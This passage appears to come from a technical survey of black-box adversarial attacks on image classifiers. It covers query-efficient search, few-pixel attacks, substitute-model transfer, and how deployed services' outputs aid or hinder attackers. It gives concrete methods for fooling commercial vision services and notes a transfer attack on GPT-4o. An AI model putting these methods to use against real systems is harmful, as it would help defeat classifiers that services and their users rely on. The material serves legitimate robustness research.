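One advantage of random search is that every successful trial moves the image, so an easy picture may need only a few queries. But the rule doesn't extract more information from each query than gradient estimation does. Suppose the margin changes in proportion to the change in the image, and let $s_1,\dots,s_n$ be its slopes along $n$ random perpendicular directions. A gradient estimate moves furthest along the steepest directions, whereas SimBA moves equally far along all of them. For the same total distance, the ratio of the two falls in the margin is

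$$\frac{\text{fall with equal steps}}{\text{fall with weighted steps}}=\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i|s_i|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i^2}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\approx 0.80$$

if the slopes follow a normal distribution. SimBA therefore makes 80% as much progress, at 1.5 queries per direction instead of the two that a two-sided estimate takes. To match the estimate's progress, it would need about 18% more queries in total.

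The large savings in the tables must therefore have other causes. Andriushchenko and colleagues varied the parts of Square Attack one at a time on ResNet-50 and found that the shape of the changes to the image made the most difference.

| Pixels changed in each trial | Signs | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | Random for every value | 401 |
| Scattered at random | One per colour | 339 |
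| A square | Random for every value | 153 |
| A rectangle | One per colour | 93 |
| A square | One per colour | 73 |

Random search needed fewer queries than Bandits on this network when it changed scattered pixels, but about three times as many as SignHunter. When it changed square blocks of pixels instead, using one sign per colour, it needed fewer queries than either method.

Squares work well because the first layer of these networks slides small filters across the picture, and each filter responds to a patch of neighbouring pixels. A change can affect a filter's output most when it covers the whole patch. If the attacker may change 36 pixels and each filter covers 3 by 3 pixels, a 6 by 6 square contains 16 complete filter positions, a 3 by 12 rectangle contains 10, and 36 isolated pixels contain none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a square, or the nearest shape to one, contains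 the most positions for a given area. Their argument covers only the first layer, but it fits the results, in which scattered pixels did far worse than rectangles, which did slightly worse than squares.

Square Attack's striped starting image also reduces the number of queries it needs. Replacing the stripes with random changes raised the average from 73 queries to 91 and the median from 11 to 26. Square Attack uses nearly all of the permitted change from its first query, whereas NES starts at the original picture and changes each pixel by 0.01 at a time.

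None of these searches is guaranteed to succeed. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a variant with random signs for every value reaches points where the gradient is as small as the attacker likes, provided the function is smooth and there are no limits on the image. Such a point need not be an adversarial example, and the proof doesn't cover the faster version with one sign per colour.

### How the attacks rank under one protocol

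BlackboxBench, a benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, removes many of the differences between tests by running 16 score-based attacks on the same pictures and networks with the same limits. On ImageNet, it uses one picture from each of the 1,000 classes and limits either the change to any pixel value to 0.03 or the Euclidean distance to 3. Untargeted attacks get 10,000 queries per picture, and targeted ones get 100,000.

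On ResNet-50, Square Attack is the best random-search attack, and SignHunter is the best of those that Zheng and colleagues class as gradient estimation. The best attacks overall combine scores with a substitute model that the attacker owns. The ranking hardly changed when Zheng and colleagues resampled the 1,000 pictures five times.

An attack's success rate depends heavily on how much it may change each pixel value, so the rate means little without that limit. With a limit of 1/255, Square Attack succeeded on 31% of pictures, and no other attack did better. With a limit of 32/255, or about 0.13, it succeeded on all of them, while NES reached 79%.

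Some pictures resisted nearly every attack. Zheng and colleagues plotted the borders between classes around a sample of pictures and found that the resistant ones lay far from any border. Most attacks also needed more queries or succeeded less often on newer designs such as ConvNeXt and vision transformers than on ResNet-50. BlackboxBench uses only $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ limits, so its rankings don't apply to few-pixel attacks.

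### Searching inside a diffusion model

Square Attack loses its advantage when the attacker searches a space other than pixels. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* moved six score-based attacks from pixels into a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in small steps. This kind of diffusion model works on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent.

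The attack converts the original photograph into a partly noisy latent and lets the model remove the noise over five steps. Before the first step and after each one, a score-based attack changes the latent slightly. It tests each change by decoding the latent into a picture and submitting that to the classifier. An attack takes at most 360 queries with 60 at each of the six points, or 720 with 120 at each.

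The table gives average accuracy over eleven classifiers, which got 89.4% of the original pictures right. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Attack on the latent | Up to 360 queries | Up to 720 queries |
|---|---|---|
| ZO-signSGD | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| NES | 24.2% | 12.6% |
| SignHunter | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Bandits | 26.6% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack | 37.7% | 24.1% |
| SimBA | 79.6% | 70.8% |

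ZO-signSGD resembles NES but measures one-sided differences. When searching the latent, both beat Square Attack and SimBA, which usually beat them on pixels. The four strongest attacks can change every value of the latent in a single query. SimBA changes one value at a time, so 60 queries barely alter the latent. A square in the latent may also not affect a classifier's filters the way a square of pixels does. These results support the view that much of Square Attack's efficiency on pixels comes from the shape of its changes.

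Two additions also steer the diffusion model itself. The first uses one extra query per step to find the class with the second-highest score, then guides the model towards it. At its stronger setting, this reduced average accuracy with ZO-signSGD from 12.1% to 6.1% but worsened image quality. FID, which measures how much a set of images differs statistically from real photographs, rose from 59.6 to 67.4. The second searches for a small change to the text prompt that guides the model. It raised FID by at most 0.7 but took up to 61 extra queries per step. Extra queries helped ZO-signSGD more when used on the latent, but helped Square Attack and SimBA more when used for the prompt search.

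These success rates cannot be compared with those in the earlier tables, because the attack does not limit how much the final pixels may change. The resulting images can have altered textures, such as a changed licence plate. Steering an image towards the classifier's second choice can also add visible features of that class, so the classifier's answer is then not simply a mistake.

### Local search: a black-box counterpart to JSMA

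An attacker who wants to change only a few pixels has to choose them well. SimBA's single-value version keeps any change that helps, so it makes many changes that each have a small effect. With a step of 0.2, its average distance of 3.98 implies it changed at least 396 colour values per picture on average. JSMA instead ranks the pixels and changes the best pair.

Local search makes a similar ranking from scores. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, describe an untargeted attack that works in rounds:

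1. In the first round, the attack picks 10% of the pixels at random.
2. It changes each of these pixels separately, submits the resulting image and records the correct class's score.
3. It ranks the pixels by how far that score fell and changes the best five together.
4. If the classifier still gives the correct class, the next round tests only pixels near those five, in squares with sides of about 10 pixels around each.

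The attack changes five pixels per round and stops after 150 rounds if it has not succeeded, so it can change at most 750 pixels. After changing a pixel, it leaves that pixel alone for the next 30 rounds. The printed algorithm sorts the scores in descending order and takes the first five, which would select the least useful pixels, but the accompanying explanation makes clear that the attack should choose the pixels that cause the largest fall in score.

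This attack uses only the correct class's score and the predicted class, which is less information than most score-based attacks need. If it checks more of the ranking, it can also push the correct class out of the top few predictions. On CIFAR-10, it raised the error rate to 97.9% when the goal was to move the correct class out of first place, and to 60.0% when the goal was to move it out of the top four.

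The attack uses one change to test a pixel and a different one to produce the final image. To test a pixel, it replaces each colour value with a number of the same sign and a chosen size, which may lie outside the range of a real image. A service that accepts only ordinary image files could therefore refuse some of the test images. To make the final change, the attack multiplies the original value by 1.5 and wraps the result around if it leaves the permitted range. On a scale from −1 to 1, 0.4 becomes 0.6, while 0.8 becomes 1.2 and wraps around to −0.8.

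Local search also keeps its five changes without checking that together they lower the score. Like JSMA, it predicts which pixels will help and then changes them, whereas Square Attack and SimBA test each change and keep it only if it works.

### How well local search works

On ImageNet, local search changed an average of 0.40% to 0.55% of the pixels in the pictures where it fooled the network, or about 200 to 276 pixels in a 224 by 224 picture. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan report error rates that include pictures the network misclassified before the attack. The fourth column below excludes those pictures, assuming the network still misclassified them after the attack.

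| Network | Error before | Error after | Correctly classified pictures fooled | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG CNN-S | 58.3% | 93.6% | 85% | 0.43% |
| VGG CNN-M | 59.0% | 91.4% | 79% | 0.40% |
| VGG CNN-M 2048 | 58.8% | 92.8% | 83% | 0.41% |
| VGG-19 | 46.4% | 72.1% | 48% | 0.55% |

Local search therefore failed on about half of the pictures that VGG-19 had classified correctly. The networks were also less accurate than they could have been. VGG-19 classified only 53.6% of the pictures correctly, whereas the BlackboxBench version, which has an extra normalisation step, classifies 74% correctly.

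The attack did better on small images. It fooled two digit classifiers on 91% and 93% of images by changing about 18 of the 784 pixels. On CIFAR-10, it fooled four networks on more than 97% of the photographs they had classified correctly by changing 31 to 38 of the 1,024 pixels.

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan compare local search with the white-box fast gradient sign method and find that local search fooled more images in most cases. The comparison is weak because the fast gradient sign method produced no adversarial images on four of the networks. The method also takes only one step, so it is far from the strongest attack that uses a network's weights.

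They give only an upper limit on the number of queries, which allows a rough estimate. On an ImageNet picture, the first round takes about 5,000 queries, and each later round takes at most about 500. Changing 200 to 276 pixels, five at a time, takes 40 to 55 rounds, or at most 25,000 to 32,000 queries. Estimating a single Jacobian with one-sided differences would take 150,529 queries for a picture of this size.

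On a digit image, four rounds of local search take at most about 1,600 queries, compared with about 12,600 for a typical JSMA attack with measured derivatives. Much of the saving comes from testing only some of the pixels. JSMA also has to reach a chosen class, while local search succeeds with any wrong one.

### What the saliency overlap shows

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan also checked whether local search finds the pixels that a derivative-based method would rank highly. They used the saliency map from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, which ranks pixels by the size of the derivative of the correct class's score. On ImageNet, the top 10% of pixels by saliency contained, on average, more than 23% of the pixels that local search changed. If the changed pixels were chosen at random, about 10% of them would fall in that group.

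The overlap is more than twice what chance would produce, which suggests that the scores contain some information about where the influential pixels are. But the statistical test overstates the certainty, because it treats the 200 or so pixels chosen in each picture as independent. They are clustered, since local search looks for new pixels near the old ones.

Much of the overlap could also come from the main object in the picture. Pixels with large derivatives tend to lie on the object, so a search that concentrated on it would overlap with them even if it chose pixels at random within that area. Comparing local search with random clusters of pixels on the object would separate the two explanations, but Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan compare it only with pixels scattered over the whole picture.

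The overlap is also small compared with what exact derivatives would give. The top 10% contains about 5,000 pixels and local search changes about 200, so an attack that changed the 200 pixels with the largest derivatives would have an overlap of 100%. More than three quarters of local search's pixels can lie outside the top 10%, partly because it starts from a random tenth of the image and then stays close to its earlier changes. The derivatives also describe small changes to the original image, while local search makes large changes to an image it has already altered.

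The overlap also doesn't show that local search reproduces JSMA's choices. JSMA's map combines the derivatives of a target class with those of all other classes, while this map uses only the correct class. Local search is closer to Wiyatno and Xu's untargeted variant, which picks pixels that lower the correct class's score. Local search can still succeed with different pixels, because many sets of pixels can fool the same classifier.

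### From one pixel to learned pixel choices

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan also tried changing a single random pixel. At their most extreme setting, changing just that pixel fooled one of their networks for about 80% of the pixels they randomly chose in CIFAR-10 photographs. But this setting gave the pixel a value far outside the range of a real image, so the result is weak evidence about images an attacker could submit.

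Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, kept the pixel's values within the normal range. Their attack uses differential evolution, which searches with a population of candidates, each a position and colour for one pixel. It combines existing candidates to make new ones and keeps a new one if its scores are better than its parent's. With 400 candidates and up to 100 generations, one run can take about 40,000 queries. The attack could make the classifier assign about two thirds of CIFAR-10 photographs to at least one wrong class, but only about one in six ImageNet pictures.

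Sparse-RS, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), applies the approach of Square Attack to few-pixel attacks. The attacker fixes the number of pixels in advance, for example 50. The attack starts by setting that many random pixels to extreme colours, with each of the three colour values at 0 or 1. In each trial, it returns some of these pixels to their original colours, changes the same number elsewhere and keeps the new set if the margin falls. It swaps fewer pixels as the search goes on.

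This method can undo a bad choice, whereas JSMA never restores a pixel it has changed. The method also measures the effect of the whole set of pixels at once. Two pixels that do little separately may work well together, and local search could miss them because it tests pixels one at a time.

BruSLeAttack (2024) also learns from earlier trials. According to *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, it takes its replacement colours from a fixed artificial image, so it only has to choose which pixels to replace. It uses Bayesian statistics to favour the positions that look most promising, based on how earlier replacements affected the score. Like JSMA, it ranks pixels, but it uses past queries instead of derivatives.

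### What the gradient adds when few pixels may change

Croce and colleagues found that untargeted Sparse-RS beat even the white-box few-pixel attacks of the time at equal pixel budgets, on digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. White-box access can never leave an attacker worse off, because an attacker who has the weights can run Sparse-RS on a private copy of the network without sending any queries. The result therefore shows that the white-box attacks of 2020 made poor use of the gradient.

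Gradients are awkward to use here because the number of changed pixels jumps from one whole number to the next. It has no useful slope to follow. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth approximation. If $\delta_i$ is the change to value $i$, they use

$$\sum_i\frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is a small positive number. A value that has not changed adds 0, and one that has changed by much more than $\sqrt{\sigma}$ adds nearly 1. With $\sigma=0.001$, a change of 0.5 adds 0.996 and a change of 0.01 adds 0.09. The attack can therefore follow a gradient that lowers the count and fools the network at the same time. Cinà and colleagues report that it succeeds more often and changes fewer values than competing few-pixel attacks.

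Sparse-PGD, by Zhong, Huang and Liu (2024), fixes the number of changed pixels, as Sparse-RS does. It splits the change into the pixels' new colours and a mask that marks their positions, and uses gradients to improve both. Zhong and colleagues combine Sparse-PGD with a black-box attack to test a network's robustness, because a gradient attack alone can miss adversarial examples. Square Attack, also a black-box attack, beats some white-box attacks on networks whose gradients are misleading.

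The older attacks give a rough idea of how many fewer pixels an attacker has to change when the gradient is available. The table compares local search with Carlini and Wagner's white-box few-pixel attack.

| Images | Local search: pixels changed | White-box attack: pixels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | About 18 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 31 to 38 | 13 |
| ImageNet pictures | 0.40% to 0.55% | 0.46% |

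The two attacks were tested on different networks and had different goals. Local search could aim for any wrong class and still failed on some images, while the white-box attack had to reach a randomly chosen class and succeeded on every ImageNet image. The white-box attack therefore performed better on digits and ImageNet than the similar pixel counts suggest, since it achieved a harder goal with about the same number of changes. On CIFAR-10, it needed fewer than half as many pixels despite the harder goal.

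## Attacking a substitute model in place of the target

Carlini and Wagner's few-pixel attack needs a network's weights, but that network doesn't have to be the target. An attacker can train or download another classifier for the same task, called a substitute or surrogate, attack it with full access, and submit the resulting image to the target. The attack succeeds if the image transfers, meaning that the target misclassifies it too.

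JSMA run this way still uses white-box access, but to the substitute rather than the target. The attacker computes every derivative from the substitute's weights, as the original algorithm requires, and sends the target no queries while choosing pixels. However, the target may not respond to the changed pixels as the substitute does.

### Training a substitute on the target's answers

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, train a substitute for a classifier that returns only labels. The attacker collects a small set of typical images, such as ten of each digit, and picks any architecture suited to images. They then repeat three steps:

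1. Submit each new image to the target and record its label.
2. Train the substitute on all the labelled images.
3. Use the substitute's Jacobian to make one new image from each existing one, and add the new images to the set.

If the target gives image $x$ the label $c$, and $F_c$ is the substitute's output for that class, the new image is

$$x+\lambda\,\text{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial F_c}{\partial x}\right)$$

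With $\lambda=0.1$, every pixel with a positive derivative increases by 0.1 and every pixel with a negative derivative decreases by 0.1. Papernot and colleagues chose these directions because the substitute's output changes quickly along them, so the target's labels for images along them help locate the target's decision boundaries. They also tried random noise as training images, but the substitutes learned nothing useful from it.

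This procedure uses a Jacobian to generate images for the target to label. It changes every pixel of an existing image by the same small amount, and the new image doesn't have to fool a classifier. JSMA instead uses a Jacobian to find the two pixels that do most to push an image towards a chosen class. An attacker can train a substitute with this procedure and then attack it with JSMA or any other white-box attack.

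The training set doubles each round, so 100 digits become 6,400 after six rounds, and each digit takes one query. A typical JSMA attack with measured derivatives takes about 12,600 queries for a single digit, whereas the attacker can reuse a substitute for any number of images. A later version of the procedure extends only a random sample of the images after the third round, which reduces the total to 2,000 queries.

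Papernot and colleagues tested the method on digit classifiers hosted by three companies.

| Host | Target's accuracy | Substitute | Altered images misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | 94.97% | Neural network | 84.24% |
| Amazon | 92.17% | Logistic regression, 800 queries | 96.19% |
| Google | 92% | Logistic regression, 800 queries | 88.94% |

These results date from 2017 and are weak evidence about current services. The researchers had trained the targets themselves by uploading digits to each service. Amazon's model was a logistic regression, which has no hidden layers. The rates include the 5% to 8% of digits that the targets would have misclassified anyway. All of the rates come from the fast gradient sign method, with changes of up to 0.3 to every pixel, rather than from JSMA.

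Suya and colleagues report that substitutes trained this way fail on complex image classification, and that a newer technique for copying a CIFAR-10 classifier takes at least four million queries. Attacks on larger images therefore mostly use published pretrained networks as substitutes.

### How well JSMA's images transfer

To compare JSMA with the fast gradient sign method, Papernot and colleagues trained nine substitutes with different architectures for a digit classifier of their own. They ran JSMA until it had changed a fixed share of the pixels, even if the substitute had already misclassified the image. The table gives the average over the nine substitutes. A pixel turned from black to white adds 1 to the total change.

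| Attack on the substitute | Pixels changed | Largest total change | Target misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 56 | 56 | 14.7% |
| JSMA | 224 | 224 | 55.5% |
| Fast gradient sign, 0.4 per pixel | 784 | 314 | 59.7% |

Papernot and colleagues found that the two attacks transferred about equally well when they made the same total change, though some substitutes favoured one and some the other. JSMA's way of choosing pixels therefore doesn't seem to be what stops its images from transferring. The problem is that changing only a few pixels limits the total change. With the target's own weights, JSMA needed to change about 32 pixels per digit. With a substitute, it changed 224, too many to count as a few-pixel attack, and still failed on almost half of the images.

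Combey and colleagues also used Jacobian-based augmentation to train a substitute for a traffic-sign classifier, then ran untargeted JSMA on the substitute. Each picture has 3,072 input values.

| Version of JSMA | Values changed | Substitute fooled | Target fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 1% (about 31) | 65.9% | 43.0% |
| Logits | 5% (about 154) | 96.0% | 71.9% |
| Probabilities | 1% (about 31) | 75.3% | 48.1% |
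| Probabilities | 5% (about 154) | 98.5% | 76.3% |

With direct access to a traffic-sign network's weights, untargeted JSMA succeeded on 91% of pictures and changed about 21 values on average. The substitute attack changed seven times as many values and succeeded less often.

The attacker can't reproduce JSMA-Z from confidence scores alone, but can run it on the substitute, whose logits are available. In this test, the attacker would have done better using probabilities.

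### When a substitute works better than the target's own weights

Some defences, such as defensive distillation, make a network's derivatives useless to an attacker without removing its adversarial examples. Papernot and colleagues found that the fast gradient sign method largely failed when it used a distilled network's own derivatives, but succeeded when it used those of a substitute. The substitute had learned roughly the same class boundaries from the target's labels, but without the flattened outputs that distillation produces.

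They found a similar effect with adversarial training, which adds adversarial images to the training set. The table shows how often the target misclassified adversarial images made using its own weights and those made using a substitute model.

| Change per pixel in training | Change per pixel in attack | Target's own weights | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.1% | 38.5% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.3% | 71.3% |
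| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.6% | 10.3% |

Training the network on small adversarial changes mostly hid the useful derivatives, so the substitute attack did better than the white-box attack. Training on larger changes made the network harder to fool with both attacks. The comparison exaggerates the value of a substitute because the white-box attack took only one step. An attacker with the target's weights could use a stronger attack, and could also train a substitute.

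### What transfer depends on

An adversarial image made on one network can fool another if the two networks' gradients agree often enough. Papernot and colleagues compared the signs of a substitute's gradients with those of its target on 10,000 images of digits. The signs agreed more often than chance would predict, mainly at pixels near the centre, where the digit is. Images made on substitutes with fewer pixels of above-chance agreement also fooled the target less often.

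The agreement can be weak. In the *Prior Convictions* test, getting about 60% of the gradient's signs right was enough to fool Inception-v3 on most images.

Attacks transfer better when the substitute's architecture is similar to the target's, but how much better is disputed. Papernot and colleagues call the effect limited. In their test of nine substitutes, however, images made using substitutes with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, fooled the target on 61% to 76% of digits, compared with 43% to 54% for substitutes without those layers. The most successful substitute had the same architecture as the target. On larger pictures, *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) reports that an attack on four substitutes at once succeeded on 78.9% and 77.8% of pictures against two convolutional networks, but on 29.9% and 33.9% against two vision transformers.

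Despite that gap, adversarial images can transfer well between convolutional networks and transformers. Zheng and colleagues tested all 144 pairings of twelve networks from four families. Images transferred reasonably well within each family, but the type of network did not reliably predict transfer between families. For example, images transferred well between ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and Swin, a transformer. They predicted transfer better by comparing the adversarial changes that work on each network.

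They also found that images transfer better between networks trained in the same way, for example two ordinary networks or two adversarially trained ones. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) argues that robust networks make better substitutes, which would give an attacker a reason to choose one even when the target is an ordinary network.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) lists the need for training data that closely resembles the target's as a main drawback of substitute attacks, along with the computation needed to copy a complicated model. For simple tasks, the data can be less similar. When Papernot and colleagues started from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, 78.7% of the altered images fooled the MetaMind classifier, compared with 84.2% when they started from 150 standard test images. The substitute also doesn't have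 to be very accurate. On traffic signs, altered images made with a substitute that was 60% accurate transferred about as well as those made with two that were 71% accurate.

Larger changes to an image transfer better, and so do attacks that continue after fooling the substitute, because an image that has only just crossed the substitute's border may still be on the correct side of the target's. Suya and colleagues found that targeted attacks fooled the substitutes on every image almost at once, while success against the target was still low. For one attack, continuing raised success against the target from under 20% to nearly 80%. Zheng and colleagues found that attacks that build up momentum from earlier steps get worse if they run for too long. An attacker who can't query the target has no direct way to tell when to stop.

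Using several substitutes at once favours changes that work on many networks. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, ran targeted attacks on up to 64 networks together, with a limit of 8/255 on the change to each value. The success rate against other networks followed

$$\text{success rate}=\alpha\log T+C$$

where $T$ is the number of substitutes and $\alpha$ and $C$ depend on the target. Each doubling therefore adds the same number of percentage points, so going from 32 substitutes to 64 helps only as much as going from one to two. The formula must fail eventually, since no rate can pass 100%.

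Liu and colleagues found that when an attack averages the gradients of many substitute networks, the gradients increasingly cancel out until the attack stops making progress, so they used a method that favours directions the networks share. With a group of CLIP image encoders, which are trained to match pictures with captions, their attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-4o, OpenAI's multimodal model of 2024. An attacker can therefore fool a model very different from an image classifier, provided the substitutes represent pictures in a similar enough way.

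### Why targeted and few-pixel images transfer less well

An untargeted image transfers if the target misclassifies it, even into a different class than the substitute does, whereas a targeted image transfers only if both networks assign it to the same chosen wrong class. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* points out that networks arrange their class regions differently, so a direction that leads to the chosen class on one network may not lead there on another.

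Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) report in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* that untargeted images from a well-known momentum attack fooled some networks up to 87.9% of the time, while its targeted images transferred about 20% of the time at best. The results with many substitutes show that targeted images can transfer more often than this.

A few poor choices can undo an attack that changes only 30 pixels, whereas an attack that changes every pixel can tolerate many wrong changes. Most few-pixel attacks also try to stop as early as possible, so their images lie only just across the decision boundary.

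Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan tested CIFAR-10 images from their local search attack on modified versions of the network they had attacked, with different learning rates, filter sizes or numbers of layers. Only 25% to 43% of the images that fooled the original also fooled a modified version, even though the networks shared a basic design and a task, which favours transfer. The search stops as soon as the original network misclassifies the image, so changing more pixels might have raised the rates, as it did for JSMA.

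### Using a few queries to correct the substitute

An attacker who can query the target doesn't have to trust the substitute completely. They can treat its gradient as one more direction to test, alongside the random directions that NES uses. If $p$ is the direction of the substitute's gradient, $u_1,\dots,u_n$ are random directions, all of length 1 and perpendicular to each other, and $g$ is the target's true gradient, the estimate is

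$$\hat g=(g\cdot p)\,p+\sum_{i=1}^{n}(g\cdot u_i)\,u_i$$

The attacker measures each product in brackets with queries, as in NES. If the substitute's gradient is unrelated to the target's, $g\cdot p$ is close to zero and that gradient adds almost nothing to the estimate. If it points the wrong way, $g\cdot p$ is negative, which reverses its direction in the estimate. A bad substitute therefore wastes only one or two queries per step.

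A good one saves thousands. If $\alpha$ is the cosine between the substitute's gradient and the true one, the squared cosine of the whole estimate averages

$$\alpha^2+(1-\alpha^2)\,\frac{n}{d-1}$$

For Inception-v3, $d$ is 268,203. A substitute with a cosine of 0.1 contributes 0.01 to this sum, while 24 random directions together add less than 0.0001. Reaching the same accuracy with random directions alone would take about 2,700 of them.

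Cheng, Dong and colleagues built the PRGF attack on this idea, and it came close to the best result in BlackboxBench, which MCG achieved. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) explains that MCG trains a generator of adversarial changes on several substitutes, then adapts it to the target with a few queries. Zheng and colleagues found that attacks of this kind kept high success rates even when the changes had to be very small.

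Label-only attackers can also use a substitute's gradient, but each measurement takes more queries. Without scores, they have to find the distance to the decision boundary along a direction by repeatedly halving an interval, with one query per halving. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) introduced Prior-OPT, which combines gradients from one or more substitutes with random directions and needs few of these measurements. Prior-OPT and a simpler variant used queries more efficiently than 11 earlier label-only attacks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

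A simpler combination is to try transfer first and search only if it fails. Suya and colleagues made adversarial images on four substitutes and ran Square Attack on the images that didn't transfer. This hybrid succeeded on every image with an average of 117 queries, compared with 2,317 for Square Attack alone. If the images that needed a search took the usual number of queries, about 95% must have transferred without one. The hybrid also did better than an earlier, more elaborate attack that used the same four substitutes to guide its gradient estimates, which took 1,242 queries and succeeded on 97.7% of images.

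BASES, an attack by Cai and colleagues, needs even fewer queries because it searches over the weights of 20 substitute models instead of hundreds of thousands of pixel values. It first makes an image that fools the weighted group. If that image doesn't fool the target, the attack makes two new images, one with a single weight raised and one with the same weight lowered. It submits both to the target and keeps the better result.

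BASES succeeded in more than 90% of targeted attacks, averaging about three queries. The first query uses equal weights and each adjustment takes two more, so a typical picture needed about one adjustment. The substitutes and targets came from the same public library of ImageNet networks, which makes transfer easier. Against Google Cloud Vision, the attack succeeded on 91% of pictures with an average of 2.9 queries, but it was untargeted, which is an easier goal.

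An attacker can also use a substitute to choose which parts of an image to query, which is closer to how JSMA uses its saliency map. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco and colleagues (2025) use a local network to map the regions that most influence its decision. Their attack, ECLIPSE, then estimates the remote model's gradient only in those regions. The attacker uses the substitute's weights to choose where to change the image and the target's scores to choose the direction of the change. This works if both networks rely on similar parts of the image, which the paper illustrates with a photograph of a cat.

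Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, return to training the substitute on the target's answers, but train a separate one for each image. The attacker trains a small network on the target's answers for the original image and the 299 images closest to it in a random sample of 10,000, then attacks this network with full access and submits the result to the target. If the target still answers correctly, the attacker adds the failed image and its answer to the training set, trains again, and limits the next search to a smaller region around that image. The method works with either scores or labels, and on ImageNet it beat existing black-box attacks, including against vision transformers.

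Chistyakova and Pautov prove that their method finds an adversarial image within a fixed number of rounds if the substitute meets certain conditions. For example, the substitute must match the target's label on every training image with some minimum confidence. The conditions can't hold for every classifier and image, because some images have no adversarial version within the permitted distance.

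## What deployed classifiers reveal, and what an attack on them costs

Most score-based attacks assume that the classifier returns a precise score for every class. Researchers disagree about how often real systems do. Brendel and colleagues wrote in 2017 that scores are rarely available in real applications, and gave self-driving cars as an example of a system that an attacker would have to fool using only its decisions. Bhagoji and colleagues pointed out that IBM, Google and Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition, all return scores to their customers. The two groups describe different systems, since a product with a built-in classifier usually shows only a decision, while a service that sells classification usually returns scores as well.

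### What services return

The table gives examples of the kinds of output that researchers described between 2017 and 2023. Providers can change their outputs, so the table may not match what each service returns now.

| Output | Example | What the attacker loses |
|---|---|---|
| A score for every class | Clarifai's filter for explicit images | Only the logits' shared constant |
| Scores for the top classes | Clarifai's larger models, which return at most 200 | The target's score, unless it is near the top |
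| Scores that don't add up to 1 | Google Cloud Vision | The known link between scores and logits |
| Rounded scores | Whole percentages on Google Cloud Vision's demonstration page | Sight of small changes |
| Labels only | Google Photos | Any measure of progress while the label stays the same |

A service with few classes can easily return every score. Clarifai's filter has two classes whose scores add up to 1, so either score gives the other. Suya and colleagues also consider a model that runs on the attacker's own computer inside a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor that hides the weights from the computer's owner. The attacker may then see every score and can send unlimited queries.

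When a service returns only the top scores, hiding the rest does little to hinder an untargeted attack. Untargeted SimBA only has to lower the correct class's score, which stays at the top of the list until the attack succeeds. A targeted attack is hindered much more, because the target class usually starts far down the list. With three classes, as in the cat photograph example, an attacker who sees 0.844 for cat and 0.114 for dog can work out that fox has the remaining 0.042. With 1,000 classes, the remainder is split among 998, and the attacker can't tell how much belongs to the target.

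This also blocks JSMA-F with measured derivatives, because it needs the target class's score from the first round. The untargeted variant by Wiyatno and Xu would still work, since it needs only the correct class's score.

Google Cloud Vision can give one picture several labels, and their scores don't add up to 1. For one picture that Ilyas and colleagues submitted, the scores of the nine listed labels added up to 6.34. Here, raising one class's score doesn't have to lower the others, so JSMA-F can't rely on the target's score alone. Subtracting the logarithms of two scores doesn't give the difference between their logits either, because that calculation assumes softmax.

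The attacker could be better off in one case. Classifiers that assign several labels often compute each score separately with a sigmoid function, $S=1/(1+e^{-Z})$. The attacker could then recover each logit exactly:

$$Z=\log\frac{S}{1-S}$$

A score of 0.91 would mean a logit of 2.3, with no unknown constant, and an attacker who could also see the scores for all the other classes could use JSMA-Z on any class in the list. But Ilyas and colleagues concluded only that Google's scores seemed to be neither probabilities nor logits. An attacker who doesn't know the function that produces the scores can still use a search such as SimBA, which only requires seeing whether a score went up or down.

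Rounding also weakens attacks that take many steps. When Bhagoji and colleagues rounded scores to two decimals, none of their gradient-estimation attacks succeeded on more than 28% of images, although the many-step versions had reached nearly 100% without rounding. They didn't change the attacks' settings, so the test doesn't show how well an attacker could do by adapting to the rounding.

Some label-only systems reveal a little more than the labels themselves. Google Photos labeled a user's pictures without giving scores, but Ilyas and colleagues note that an attacker could see the order of the labels. A face-recognition system that answers only "match" or "no match" reveals less.

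### Starting from a picture of the target class

Ilyas and colleagues designed an attack for services that don't return a score for the label the attacker wants. Suppose the attacker wants a photograph of skiers to be labeled "dog". At first "dog" is not in the returned list, so the attacker can't tell from a query whether a small change helps. The attack therefore starts from a photograph of a dog and gradually turns it into the photograph of the skiers while keeping "dog" in the list.

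It does this by limiting how far each pixel may be from its value in the skiing photograph, and then tightening the limit. If a pixel has a value of 0.20 in the skiing photograph and 0.90 in the dog photograph, a limit of 0.50 lowers it to 0.70, and a limit of 0.30 lowers it to 0.50. A limit of 0.05 lowers it to 0.25, and by then a person sees only the skiers.

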